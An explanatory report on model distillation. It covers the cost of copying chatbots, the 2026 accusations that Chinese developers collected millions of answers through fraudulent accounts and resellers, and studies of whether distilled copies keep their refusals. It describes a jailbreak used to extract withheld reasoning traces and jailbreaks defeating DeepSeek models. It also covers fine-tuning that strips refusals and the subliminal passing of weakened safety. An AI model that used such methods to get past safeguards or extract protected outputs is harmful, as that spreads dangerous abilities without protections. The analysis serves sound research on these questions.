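In all these experiments, the student learns to behave like the teacher but has entirely different weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered a model's own weights for one layer, the last. This layer turns a list of perhaps a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every token in a much larger vocabulary. The scores can vary only in as many independent ways as there are internal numbers. Given enough outputs, an attacker can therefore use standard algebra to work out the length of the internal list and also the layer's weights, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. For under $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They also found the length of the list in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its last layer would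 cost less than $2,000. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), shows that outputs can also reveal a narrow layer just beneath the last one. The recovered layers are far from a working copy, since most of the model's computation happens in deeper layers, which nobody has recovered from its answers.

### What is cheap to copy

Copying a chatbot's manner costs a few hundred dollars. Training a model to reason about mathematics in a particular way can cost even less. Training s1 took seven chip-hours, which comes to about $14 at $2 an hour, the rent DeepSeek assumes for a similar chip. That excludes the cost of the reasoning traces. DeepSeek put the cost of producing R1 from its base model at $294,000, including $10,000 to create the fine-tuning data. A single narrow skill, such as answering one type of factual question, can also be taught with a few thousand examples.

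Broad factual knowledge is still hard to copy, because a student learns mainly the facts that appear in its data. Competence as an agent is also hard to copy, and students have stayed well behind their teachers at it. Counting only the compute used for imitation also leaves out the base model, which takes the most compute to train. Vicuna took 192 chip-hours (one day on eight chips), but Meta had already used 135,000 chip-hours to train LLaMA 13B, its base model.

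How much a student gains depends heavily on that earlier investment, because a small set of examples is enough only when the student already has most of the knowledge it needs. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared Qwen models trained on s1's 1,000 questions with DeepSeek's students of the same size, trained on 800,000 samples. At 32 billion parameters, both students scored about 60% on graduate-level science, but DeepSeek's scored far higher on AIME. At 14 billion, the student trained on 1,000 examples also fell behind on science, scoring 41% against 56%.

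Gudibande and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a company is safest from imitation when its base model is far better than anyone else's, and most exposed when its advantage lies in fine-tuning. Since then, the best open-weight models have come within a year of the best closed ones, so even a hobbyist can start with a capable student model. A rival developer with its own large base model, the computing power to train it and the money for millions of queries is much better equipped to copy a chatbot than any of the academics in these experiments.

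## Reports of large distillation campaigns

The academics who copied chatbots mostly used thousands of answers. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported that outsiders were collecting answers from their models on a much larger scale, and three American government agencies accused six Chinese developers of relying on the practice.

The reports combine two claims that need different evidence. Anthropic can see in its own records who sent requests to Claude and how many, but it can't see what happened to the answers or how much they improved another company's model.

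### Anthropic's first report

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had identified each company "with high confidence" from IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

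| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Evidence specific to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Request details that led to particular researchers; shared payment methods; synchronised timing |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Work as an agent, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request details that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
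| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use as an agent | Request details and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, but its requests are the hardest to explain innocently, because an engineer who only wanted help with a program would have little use for them. Some had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Others had Claude score answers against a list of criteria, so that it could serve as the grader in reinforcement learning. A third group had it produce acceptable versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

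Moonshot and MiniMax mostly targeted coding and agentic tasks, which many paying customers also use Claude for. Engineers at AI companies write a lot of software, and a request's metadata can show who sent it without showing why. Anthropic says the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use, but the only prompt it published was an approximation. Some of the 13 million exchanges may therefore have been ordinary programming.

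Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could compare the traffic with the launch. This strengthens the case against MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many legitimate customers also switch on the first day, so the match between the traffic and MiniMax's product plans is better evidence.

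### How the requests reached the models

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Developers there use Claude through resellers, which run large networks of accounts and forward their customers' requests. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests for training data with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

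In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe the same market and call the resellers "transfer stations". Developers also got access through cloud providers and through aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one API and automatically obscure details about the user. If a provider blocked one route, the developers' software switched to another. The developers saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams.

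Spreading the work over many accounts makes each one look unremarkable. Anthropic's February totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. The company has to find the pattern across accounts, and traffic from the reseller's other customers makes that harder.

Resellers also make the totals harder to interpret. A programmer in Shanghai who wants to use Claude may go through the same reseller as a company collecting training data. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, makes this point in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a companion to its October 2026 report. Using a reseller does not by itself prove that a customer is distilling. Anthropic therefore has to sort one reseller's traffic by customer, and outsiders cannot check how well it does so.

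### Alibaba, and customers' conversations

In June 2026 Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. According to a news report carried by Euronext, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 640,000 exchanges a day, or only about 26 per account if all were active throughout.

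By September the figure was much higher. Internazionale reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At the peak, each account averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. This total and the earlier one overlap in May and early June, so they can't be added. SCSP's headline figure of at least 44.8 million exchanges combines Anthropic's February and June disclosures. SCSP labels these as Anthropic's allegations, not independently verified counts.

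Anthropic's September report named seven Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Xiaomi, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Some operators paid with stolen credit cards or used illegally obtained API keys. Alibaba's campaign targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly routed live conversations with their own customers through Claude, rather than sending prompts in bulk, and used the responses as training data. Some conversations contained sensitive information. If this is true, the companies exposed their customers' data to an American competitor and also got a record of what their customers actually ask, which is more useful than invented prompts.

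Distillation is also harder to count when a company answers its customers with Claude's words, because doing so improves its product immediately, whether or not it later trains on the answers. ClawBeat reports that other developers bought transcripts from resellers. Those transcripts might record ordinary conversations, which nothing in Anthropic's records would mark as part of a distillation campaign.

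### OpenAI's and Google's reports

OpenAI first said it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek in January 2025, days after R1 came out. It gave more detail in a memo to American lawmakers on 12 February 2026. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) describes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek was using "obfuscated methods" to get past its defences and "free-ride" on the work of leading companies. OpenAI had linked some of the accounts involved to DeepSeek employees.

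Just Security treats OpenAI's memo as corroboration of Anthropic's findings. Two companies with separate records independently named DeepSeek, which makes a simple mistake less likely. But both compete with DeepSeek and have asked for stronger controls on exports to China, so both have an interest in making the accusation.

OpenAI's most detailed account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026, describes an effort, begun in the first week of July, to collect training material from the reasoning traces that OpenAI withholds from its answers. The operators used a kind of jailbreak, manipulating their exchanges with the models to reproduce those traces. They did not break OpenAI's encryption, enter a database or get direct access to users' stored conversations.

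OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), it offered no hard evidence for that link. OpenAI's evidence that someone was extracting reasoning is therefore stronger than its public evidence about who did it. Even if the link is correct, it doesn't show whether Moonshot directed those people.

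In November, OpenAI followed up with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The company was banning from several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week for belonging to coordinated networks, and the rate had risen sharply in the summer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). The number of bans reflects how hard OpenAI is trying, but it doesn't measure how much text the accounts collected before they closed, and a reseller that replaces its accounts every week adds to the number of bans each time.

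In February 2026, Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder. It blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge but named no specific group. A campaign of that size is comparable to the one Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek and less than 1% the size of the one Anthropic attributed to MiniMax.

### The agencies' advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI make the broadest claims, in an advisory published on 8 September 2026. They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies conclude that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development rather than a supplement to it.

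Their section on DeepSeek gives no number of accounts or exchanges. It does list American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, and outsiders can compare this list with public release dates. DeepSeek first released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At least eight of the 12 listed models came out later:

| Listed model | Released | Next version of V3 or R1 |
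|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
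| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

DeepSeek kept updating both models, so the list isn't impossible. Claude 3.7 could have been a source for the March 2025 version of V3, and GPT-5 for V3.2 in December. But R1 was last updated in May 2025, too early for the four newest American models to have been sources for any version of it. Claude Sonnet 4 is a very unlikely source because it came out only six days before that update. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also fall outside the period the agencies gave, unless "mid-2025" extends to the end of September.

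The most charitable reading is that the agencies combined evidence about several versions and described it carelessly. That would leave the accusation largely intact for DeepSeek's later models but weaken it for the original V3 and R1, which made DeepSeek famous for doing so much with so little money. Of the listed models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available before those two, and neither produces reasoning traces. The list omits OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model whose hidden traces would have been most useful to DeepSeek in late 2024.

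A smaller oddity is that the list for Moonshot includes GPT-OSS-20B, which nobody needs a fraudulent account to use because OpenAI gives away its weights. The agencies also say that MiniMax distilled Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, which came out about three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro, though again a later version of M2 could explain this. They also report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, which supports the suspicion that some of the traffic from these companies is ordinary work.

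None of this shows that the companies are innocent. The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish, and their description of the resale market matches Anthropic's. But the agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of these companies' work, and scale alone can't establish that. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

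### What the answers would cost

One can estimate what a developer would pay for this much text:

cost = exchanges × output tokens per exchange × price per token

Suppose that an answer averages 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, and costs $15 per million tokens, which was Anthropic's list price for its mid-sized Sonnet models in 2025. The 16 million exchanges in the February report then amount to 32 billion tokens and cost about $480,000. On the same assumptions, the separate campaigns come to:

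| Campaign | Exchanges | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | $4,500 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | $102,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | $390,000 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 57.6 billion | $864,000 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 302 billion | $4.5 million |

All the exchanges in Anthropic's February report would have cost less than a tenth of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave for training V3, which is the best-known published training cost. They would have cost more than the $294,000 that DeepSeek says it spent turning its base model into R1.

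The estimate leaves out the input, which can cost more than the output when the model works as an agent, because the program resends the whole session at every step. With 20,000 input tokens per exchange at $3 per million, the February total would rise by $960,000 to $1.44 million. Shared subscriptions and discounts for repeated text would lower it, and someone using a stolen card pays nothing. Resellers may charge more or less than the list price. The developer also has to pay people to write prompts and discard bad answers, and then has to train the student.

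DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is just as incomplete. It covers chip rental for training V3 and excludes staff, earlier experiments and data. The agencies call it misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of data DeepSeek acquired by distillation. If they mean the purchase price, the omission is small. The exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would add less than 0.1%, and ten billion tokens would add $150,000. The omission is enormous if "true cost" includes what American companies spent to build models that could give those answers, but no developer counts such costs for the earlier work it builds on.

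Raising the price of a chatbot's answers a little won't deter a company that can afford to train a large model, because it can easily afford the answers.

### Whether such volumes explain the models

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been more useful than their size suggests, which on the assumptions above is about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain V3. Distillation usually takes place in post-training, where good examples are scarce. The s1 paper greatly improved a model's mathematics with 1,000 traces. DeepSeek made 264,000 comparisons to get the 66,000 pairs of answers it used for one of its own reward models. With 150,000 exchanges, it could have produced a useful part of such a dataset, though hardly the core of a company's research.

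In the experiment where Claude taught small models command-line work, Claude needed an average of 3.8 turns per task. At that rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cover about 3.4 million tasks, more than 400 times as many as the small models learned from. A developer could teach its own model a great deal about coding with that much material, provided that the model was already good enough to learn from it.

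The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its flagship model, Kimi K3. This claim is harder to reconcile with the dates when Fable was available. Fable was available for three days before its suspension in June, and then again from 1 July. By 23 July, researchers were already arguing in public about how Moonshot had built K3. Moonshot therefore had less than four weeks of access to Fable before that debate, too little time to shape the pretraining of a large model. It could have been enough for a late round of fine-tuning, which can take hours. Anthropic found one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

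Benchmark results don't settle the question either. SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. It therefore shrank most before or around the time the agencies say the campaigns began, and grew while they were under way. It might have grown more without the campaigns. SCSP warns that convergence does not establish causation and that the benchmarks cannot separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

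To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without the answers from the American models. Only the accused companies could do that, and they have no reason to publish the result.

American officials and analysts also disagree about how long the benefit lasts. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued in an April 2026 memo that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, thinks that each generation of distilled models gives Chinese developers lasting gains. It cites MiniMax, which says that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. The two views are about different things. Blocking access would not remove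 what a student model has already learned, and that model can still help build its successor. But a developer that had relied on new answers from the original model would have to find another way to keep improving.

### The replies

After the Trump administration accused Moonshot in July of illegally using Anthropic's technology, the Chinese government insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). The Commerce Ministry later said the American charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

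Alibaba did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment in June or September. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), the state-run Global Times quoted Tian Feng, the former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate. Its complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service, which these remarks do not address.

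In its published account of R1, DeepSeek wrote that it had not deliberately added text from OpenAI's models in the last phase of V3's pretraining, but that web pages it collected contained many answers written by those models. This is a plausible explanation of how some of OpenAI's style could have got into V3. The most serious accusations, however, concern stages after pretraining.

Some researchers outside China also doubt the American account. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that they pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, and that some drew attention to K3's technical innovations. These innovations don't rule out distillation, because a company can design a better network and still train it on the answers of another company's model.

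Others object to these complaints because all three American companies trained their own models on text that other people wrote, mostly without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. When The Decoder reported that Google and OpenAI were alleging data theft, it added "yes, you read that right". Fortune (2026) presents the February dispute as partly a question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

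This objection counts against the word "theft" and the idea that a model's output belongs to its owner in a way that a novelist's book does not, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place. SCSP uses authorisation as its criterion, so it considers it wrong to use deception or get round access controls to reproduce a competitor's abilities. The fraudulent accounts are wrong by that standard, but it is difficult to see why downloading pirated books would not be wrong too.

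### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't read the accusing companies' traffic records, but they can examine the accused companies' published models. Many of these are open-weight, and some come with unusually detailed descriptions of their training. DeepSeek described the reinforcement learning behind R1, and other researchers have since used similar training to improve the reasoning of base models. A developer can therefore get such gains without a stronger teacher, but outsiders can't confirm that DeepSeek did so, because it did not publish its training data.

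A model giving the wrong name for itself is weaker evidence of distillation than it may seem. After its release, V3 sometimes told users that it was ChatGPT. Training on ChatGPT's answers would cause this, but so would training on the web pages that DeepSeek mentioned, since by 2024 the internet had a lot of text in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT. A model that gives the right name may still have been distilled, because a developer can replace the teacher's name throughout the training data or get the teacher to use another one. The agencies say that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product.

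Style is harder to disguise completely. The Berkeley student models of 2023 picked up ChatGPT's habit of answering in lists, and a classifier trained on many models' writing can detect subtler habits. But a match in style doesn't show whether a developer queried the teacher or trained on published conversations or the outputs of another student of the same teacher. It is also weak evidence of how much ability the student gained.

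The American companies could run a more direct test on models with public weights. Anthropic knows which answers it sent to the suspect accounts. It could have Claude write new answers to the same prompts, then measure the probability that the accused company's model assigns to each set. A model trained on neither set should assign them about equal probabilities. Consistently higher probabilities for the answers Anthropic sent would be good evidence that the model was trained on them. The test could miss such training, because a single pass over a very large dataset might change the probabilities too little to detect. Anthropic's February report includes no test of this kind.

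## Tests of the copies: whether safeguards survive distillation

When Anthropic reported the first three distillation campaigns in February 2026, it warned that the resulting models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them, but it published no test of those models. The warning may be right about only some safeguards, because a copy can lack protection for several unrelated reasons.

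Distillation doesn't copy classifiers or account monitoring, because they run on the teacher's servers and the customer collects only answers. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, classifiers stopped most of the computer-generated jailbreaks that got past Claude's own refusals. Without the classifiers, even a student that imitated the model perfectly, including its refusals, would be easy to jailbreak.

A student can learn from its teacher to refuse only if the collected answers include refusals. A developer that wants a better programming model asks programming questions, and the teacher answers nearly all of them. The developer may also discard the few refusals it gets, along with other useless answers.

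Imitators often start from a chat model that has already had safety training, and fine-tuning it on new data can also weaken its refusals, even if the data are harmless. Most of the experiments measure this loss.

### Refusals after harmless training

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data could make it answer harmful requests. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found the same in newer models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 6.2% of a standard set of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 75.4% after training on 100 examples from the Alpaca dataset. Alpaca's answers came from an OpenAI model, so this was small-scale distillation. But the teacher made little difference, because training on 100 examples from Dolly, a dataset written by people, raised the rate to 66.9%.

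Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the 100 Alpaca examples that pushed its weights least against the safety training, and it still answered between 53% and 67% of the harmful requests, depending on how they ranked the examples. This suggests that the loss of refusals isn't caused only by a few harmless examples that happen to push against that training. They argue that fine-tuning leaves the model mostly able to recognize harm but weakens the link between recognition and refusal. In a version of the model with extra safety training, they copied the final layer's activations from before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned model. This restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing over complying at the start of an answer.

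The 75.4% exaggerates what a competent imitator would see, because the same training damaged the model in other ways. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, barely better than guessing among four options. Nobody would want that copy. Guo and colleagues also tried LoRA, a common method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones:

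| Model and training method | Examples | Harmful requests answered | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 0 | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Llama, all weights | 100 | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 100 | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| Llama, LoRA | 5,000 | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, before training | 0 | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 5,000 | 9.1% | 71.7% |

A student can therefore lose many of its refusals while staying useful, as Llama did, but the Qwen model lost hardly any under the same treatment. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training with LoRA on school mathematics problems substantially reduced refusals, and describes a training method that largely prevents this.

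In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested distillation that also uses the teacher's probabilities. In each of three model families, they trained a small chat model (the student) on the Dolly data, with and without chat markers, the special tokens that separate a user's message from the reply. Half of the loss came from the probabilities of a larger chat model (the teacher) and half from the reference answers. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each student answered on the test where its refusal rate fell most.

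| Student | Before | Distilled without chat markers | Distilled with chat markers | Chat markers but no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

For Gemma and Qwen, training on the reference answers alone weakened refusals as much as distillation did, so the further training seems to have been the cause. The teachers had been through safety training, but matching their probabilities on harmless text did not protect the students' refusals. On an easier test, no distilled student answered more than 6% of the requests. Training with chat markers did more damage, but an imitator has a reason to use them because the students trained that way followed instructions better.

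Distillation can also leave a student almost unchanged. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) had two chat models answer harmless prompts, then trained a fresh copy of each model on that model's answers. The Llama-2 student answered 2% of harmful requests and its teacher 1%, while the Qwen student answered 6% and its teacher 4%. The students were trained on answers like those they would already have written, so there was little for the training to change. A model trained on another company's chatbot would have to change more to match its teacher.

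Only one of these experiments copied a specialised product. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model, for about $12. The copy gave unsafe replies to 86% of red-team prompts, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for the Llama model before training. The rise from 46% to 86% suggests that the Llama model lost some of its original caution. The comparison with Meditron is weaker evidence for Jahan and Sun's conclusion that medical skill transfers and safety doesn't, because Meditron failed on two thirds of the prompts and so had little safety to pass on.

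### Safety that carries over or costs little to add

Lost refusals are easy to restore. After training on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero, and after training on 5,000 they needed 50. Making the model begin its reply with an apology also reduced harmful answers without retraining, from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama.

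Imitators can also copy refusals deliberately. Guo and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals written by GPT-4o, and afterwards neither model answered any of the harmful requests in the test. Training on 256 safety examples had the same effect. The larger set lowered Llama's general knowledge score by 5.6 percentage points and the smaller one by 2.2, while Qwen lost less than one point with either. The test used plain requests without jailbreaks, so it doesn't show that the models could resist them. The new refusals were also fragile. After all its weights were trained further on 100 Alpaca examples, the Llama model trained on 10,000 refusals answered 59.6% of the harmful requests. A developer that wants its copy to refuse such requests therefore has to do the safety training last, or repeat it.

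Distillation can pass on caution selectively. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly everything, including harmless instructions, but its students became safer without learning to refuse those. Other students become safer but also refuse more harmless requests. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher leaked private information in 49.7% of cases under one attack, compared with 96.5% for ordinary chat models. But they also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, while the chat models refused almost none.

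These results suggest that Anthropic's warning is too strong if it means that a distilled model will inevitably lack refusals. A company that can organise millions of queries can also add a few hundred safety examples. But it may choose not to, for example if its customers prefer a model that rarely refuses.

### Subliminal learning

A student can sometimes pick up a trait from unrelated data. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning when they reported it in 2025. They told a teacher model to love cats, had it continue lists of random numbers, and removed any output that contained anything other than numbers. A student trained on the rest became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

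If this worked between any two models, a rival might unknowingly copy a chatbot's caution along with its programming skill, or copy a hidden fault. The main theoretical explanation suggests that it should work best when teacher and student start from the same base model. Suppose that they begin with identical weights and that further training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by:

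s = η JᵀJΔ

Here η is the size of the step. Multiplying this change by Δ shows whether it points in the same direction as the teacher's own change:

Δ · s = η |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and normally moves it closer, whatever the prompts are about. Δ contains everything that the teacher's further training changed, including the liking for cats, and the student can pick up some of those changes by training on the numbers. If the student starts from a different base model, the guarantee no longer holds, because its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons and its J is a different matrix.

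The guarantee covers only one small step, and the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With a suitable LoRA setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its replies about favourite animals when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect after training all the weights of a much smaller model, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

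Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student need to share a base model. They compared students of biased teachers with control students of unbiased ones, and counted how often a biased teacher's student preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, this happened in 97% of runs, and the median gain in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, from a different developer, it happened in 14% of runs, with a median gain of 2.5 points. The effect can therefore occur without a common base model, but it is much weaker. All the models were small, with about a billion parameters or fewer.

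The experiment by König and colleagues is more relevant to safety. They weakened a teacher's refusals by pushing its activations away from the refusal direction, had it answer only harmless prompts and trained a student that started from the same model. They measured how much of the weakness the student picked up:

τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − normal teacher's rate)

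The most heavily weakened Qwen teacher answered 92% of harmful requests and its student 60%, compared with 4% for the normal teacher and 6% for the control student. That gives τ = 54/88, or 0.61, so the student's increase was about three fifths of the teacher's. When a Llama-2 teacher answered 45%, its student answered 5%, but when the teacher answered 94%, the student answered 25%. König and colleagues didn't check whether pushing the activations in a random direction would have had a similar effect. The weakened teachers may also have answered harmless prompts in a visibly more compliant way, which a student could learn without any hidden signal.

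A rival that copies Claude or GPT starts from its own base model because Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs private. Subliminal learning therefore gives the copy little of the teacher's caution and few of its hidden faults. It matters more when a company distils one of its own models into another, or when someone trains an open-weight model on answers from a modified version of the same model. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects. Training on millions of varied answers is closer to that situation than training on lists of numbers. But ordinary prose can also convey a preference openly, through its examples and advice, so less of the transfer may be subliminal.

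### Tests of models said to be distilled

Outsiders began comparing Chinese and American safeguards soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. SecurityWeek reports that Cisco ran an automatic jailbreaking program on 50 harmful prompts and got R1 to answer all of them, while OpenAI's o1 answered 26%. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including distillation, might have compromised R1's safety. The other models tested answered between 36% and 96% of the prompts, so R1 did only slightly worse than the weakest of them.

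The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) followed with a larger evaluation in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a common jailbreak got R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models, to answer 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models across several kinds of harmful request.

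CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own computers, without any protection that DeepSeek might add on its servers. But missing classifiers probably don't explain the whole gap. One of the four American models was gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. If the 8% is an average over all four, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three answered none.

DeepSeek's refusals later improved against plain requests but not against jailbreaks. In *Security Stress Test*, a report for FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but three jailbreaks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. One of the three jailbreaks had circulated on social media for the previous version and worked unchanged. The researchers used DeepSeek's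 official API, so the company could have screened the exchanges with classifiers. It either had none for these subjects or had ineffective ones.

Z.ai, another accused developer, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved writing software exploits with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

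In that comparison, CAISI tested each model as users receive it, the American models with their classifiers on and GLM-5.2 with nothing added. This is the right test of how much protection each product gives, but it is less suited to finding out whether GLM-5.2's own training was worse, because the American models also had classifiers protecting them. CAISI also points out that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so the model is at least as easy to misuse as jailbreak tests suggest.

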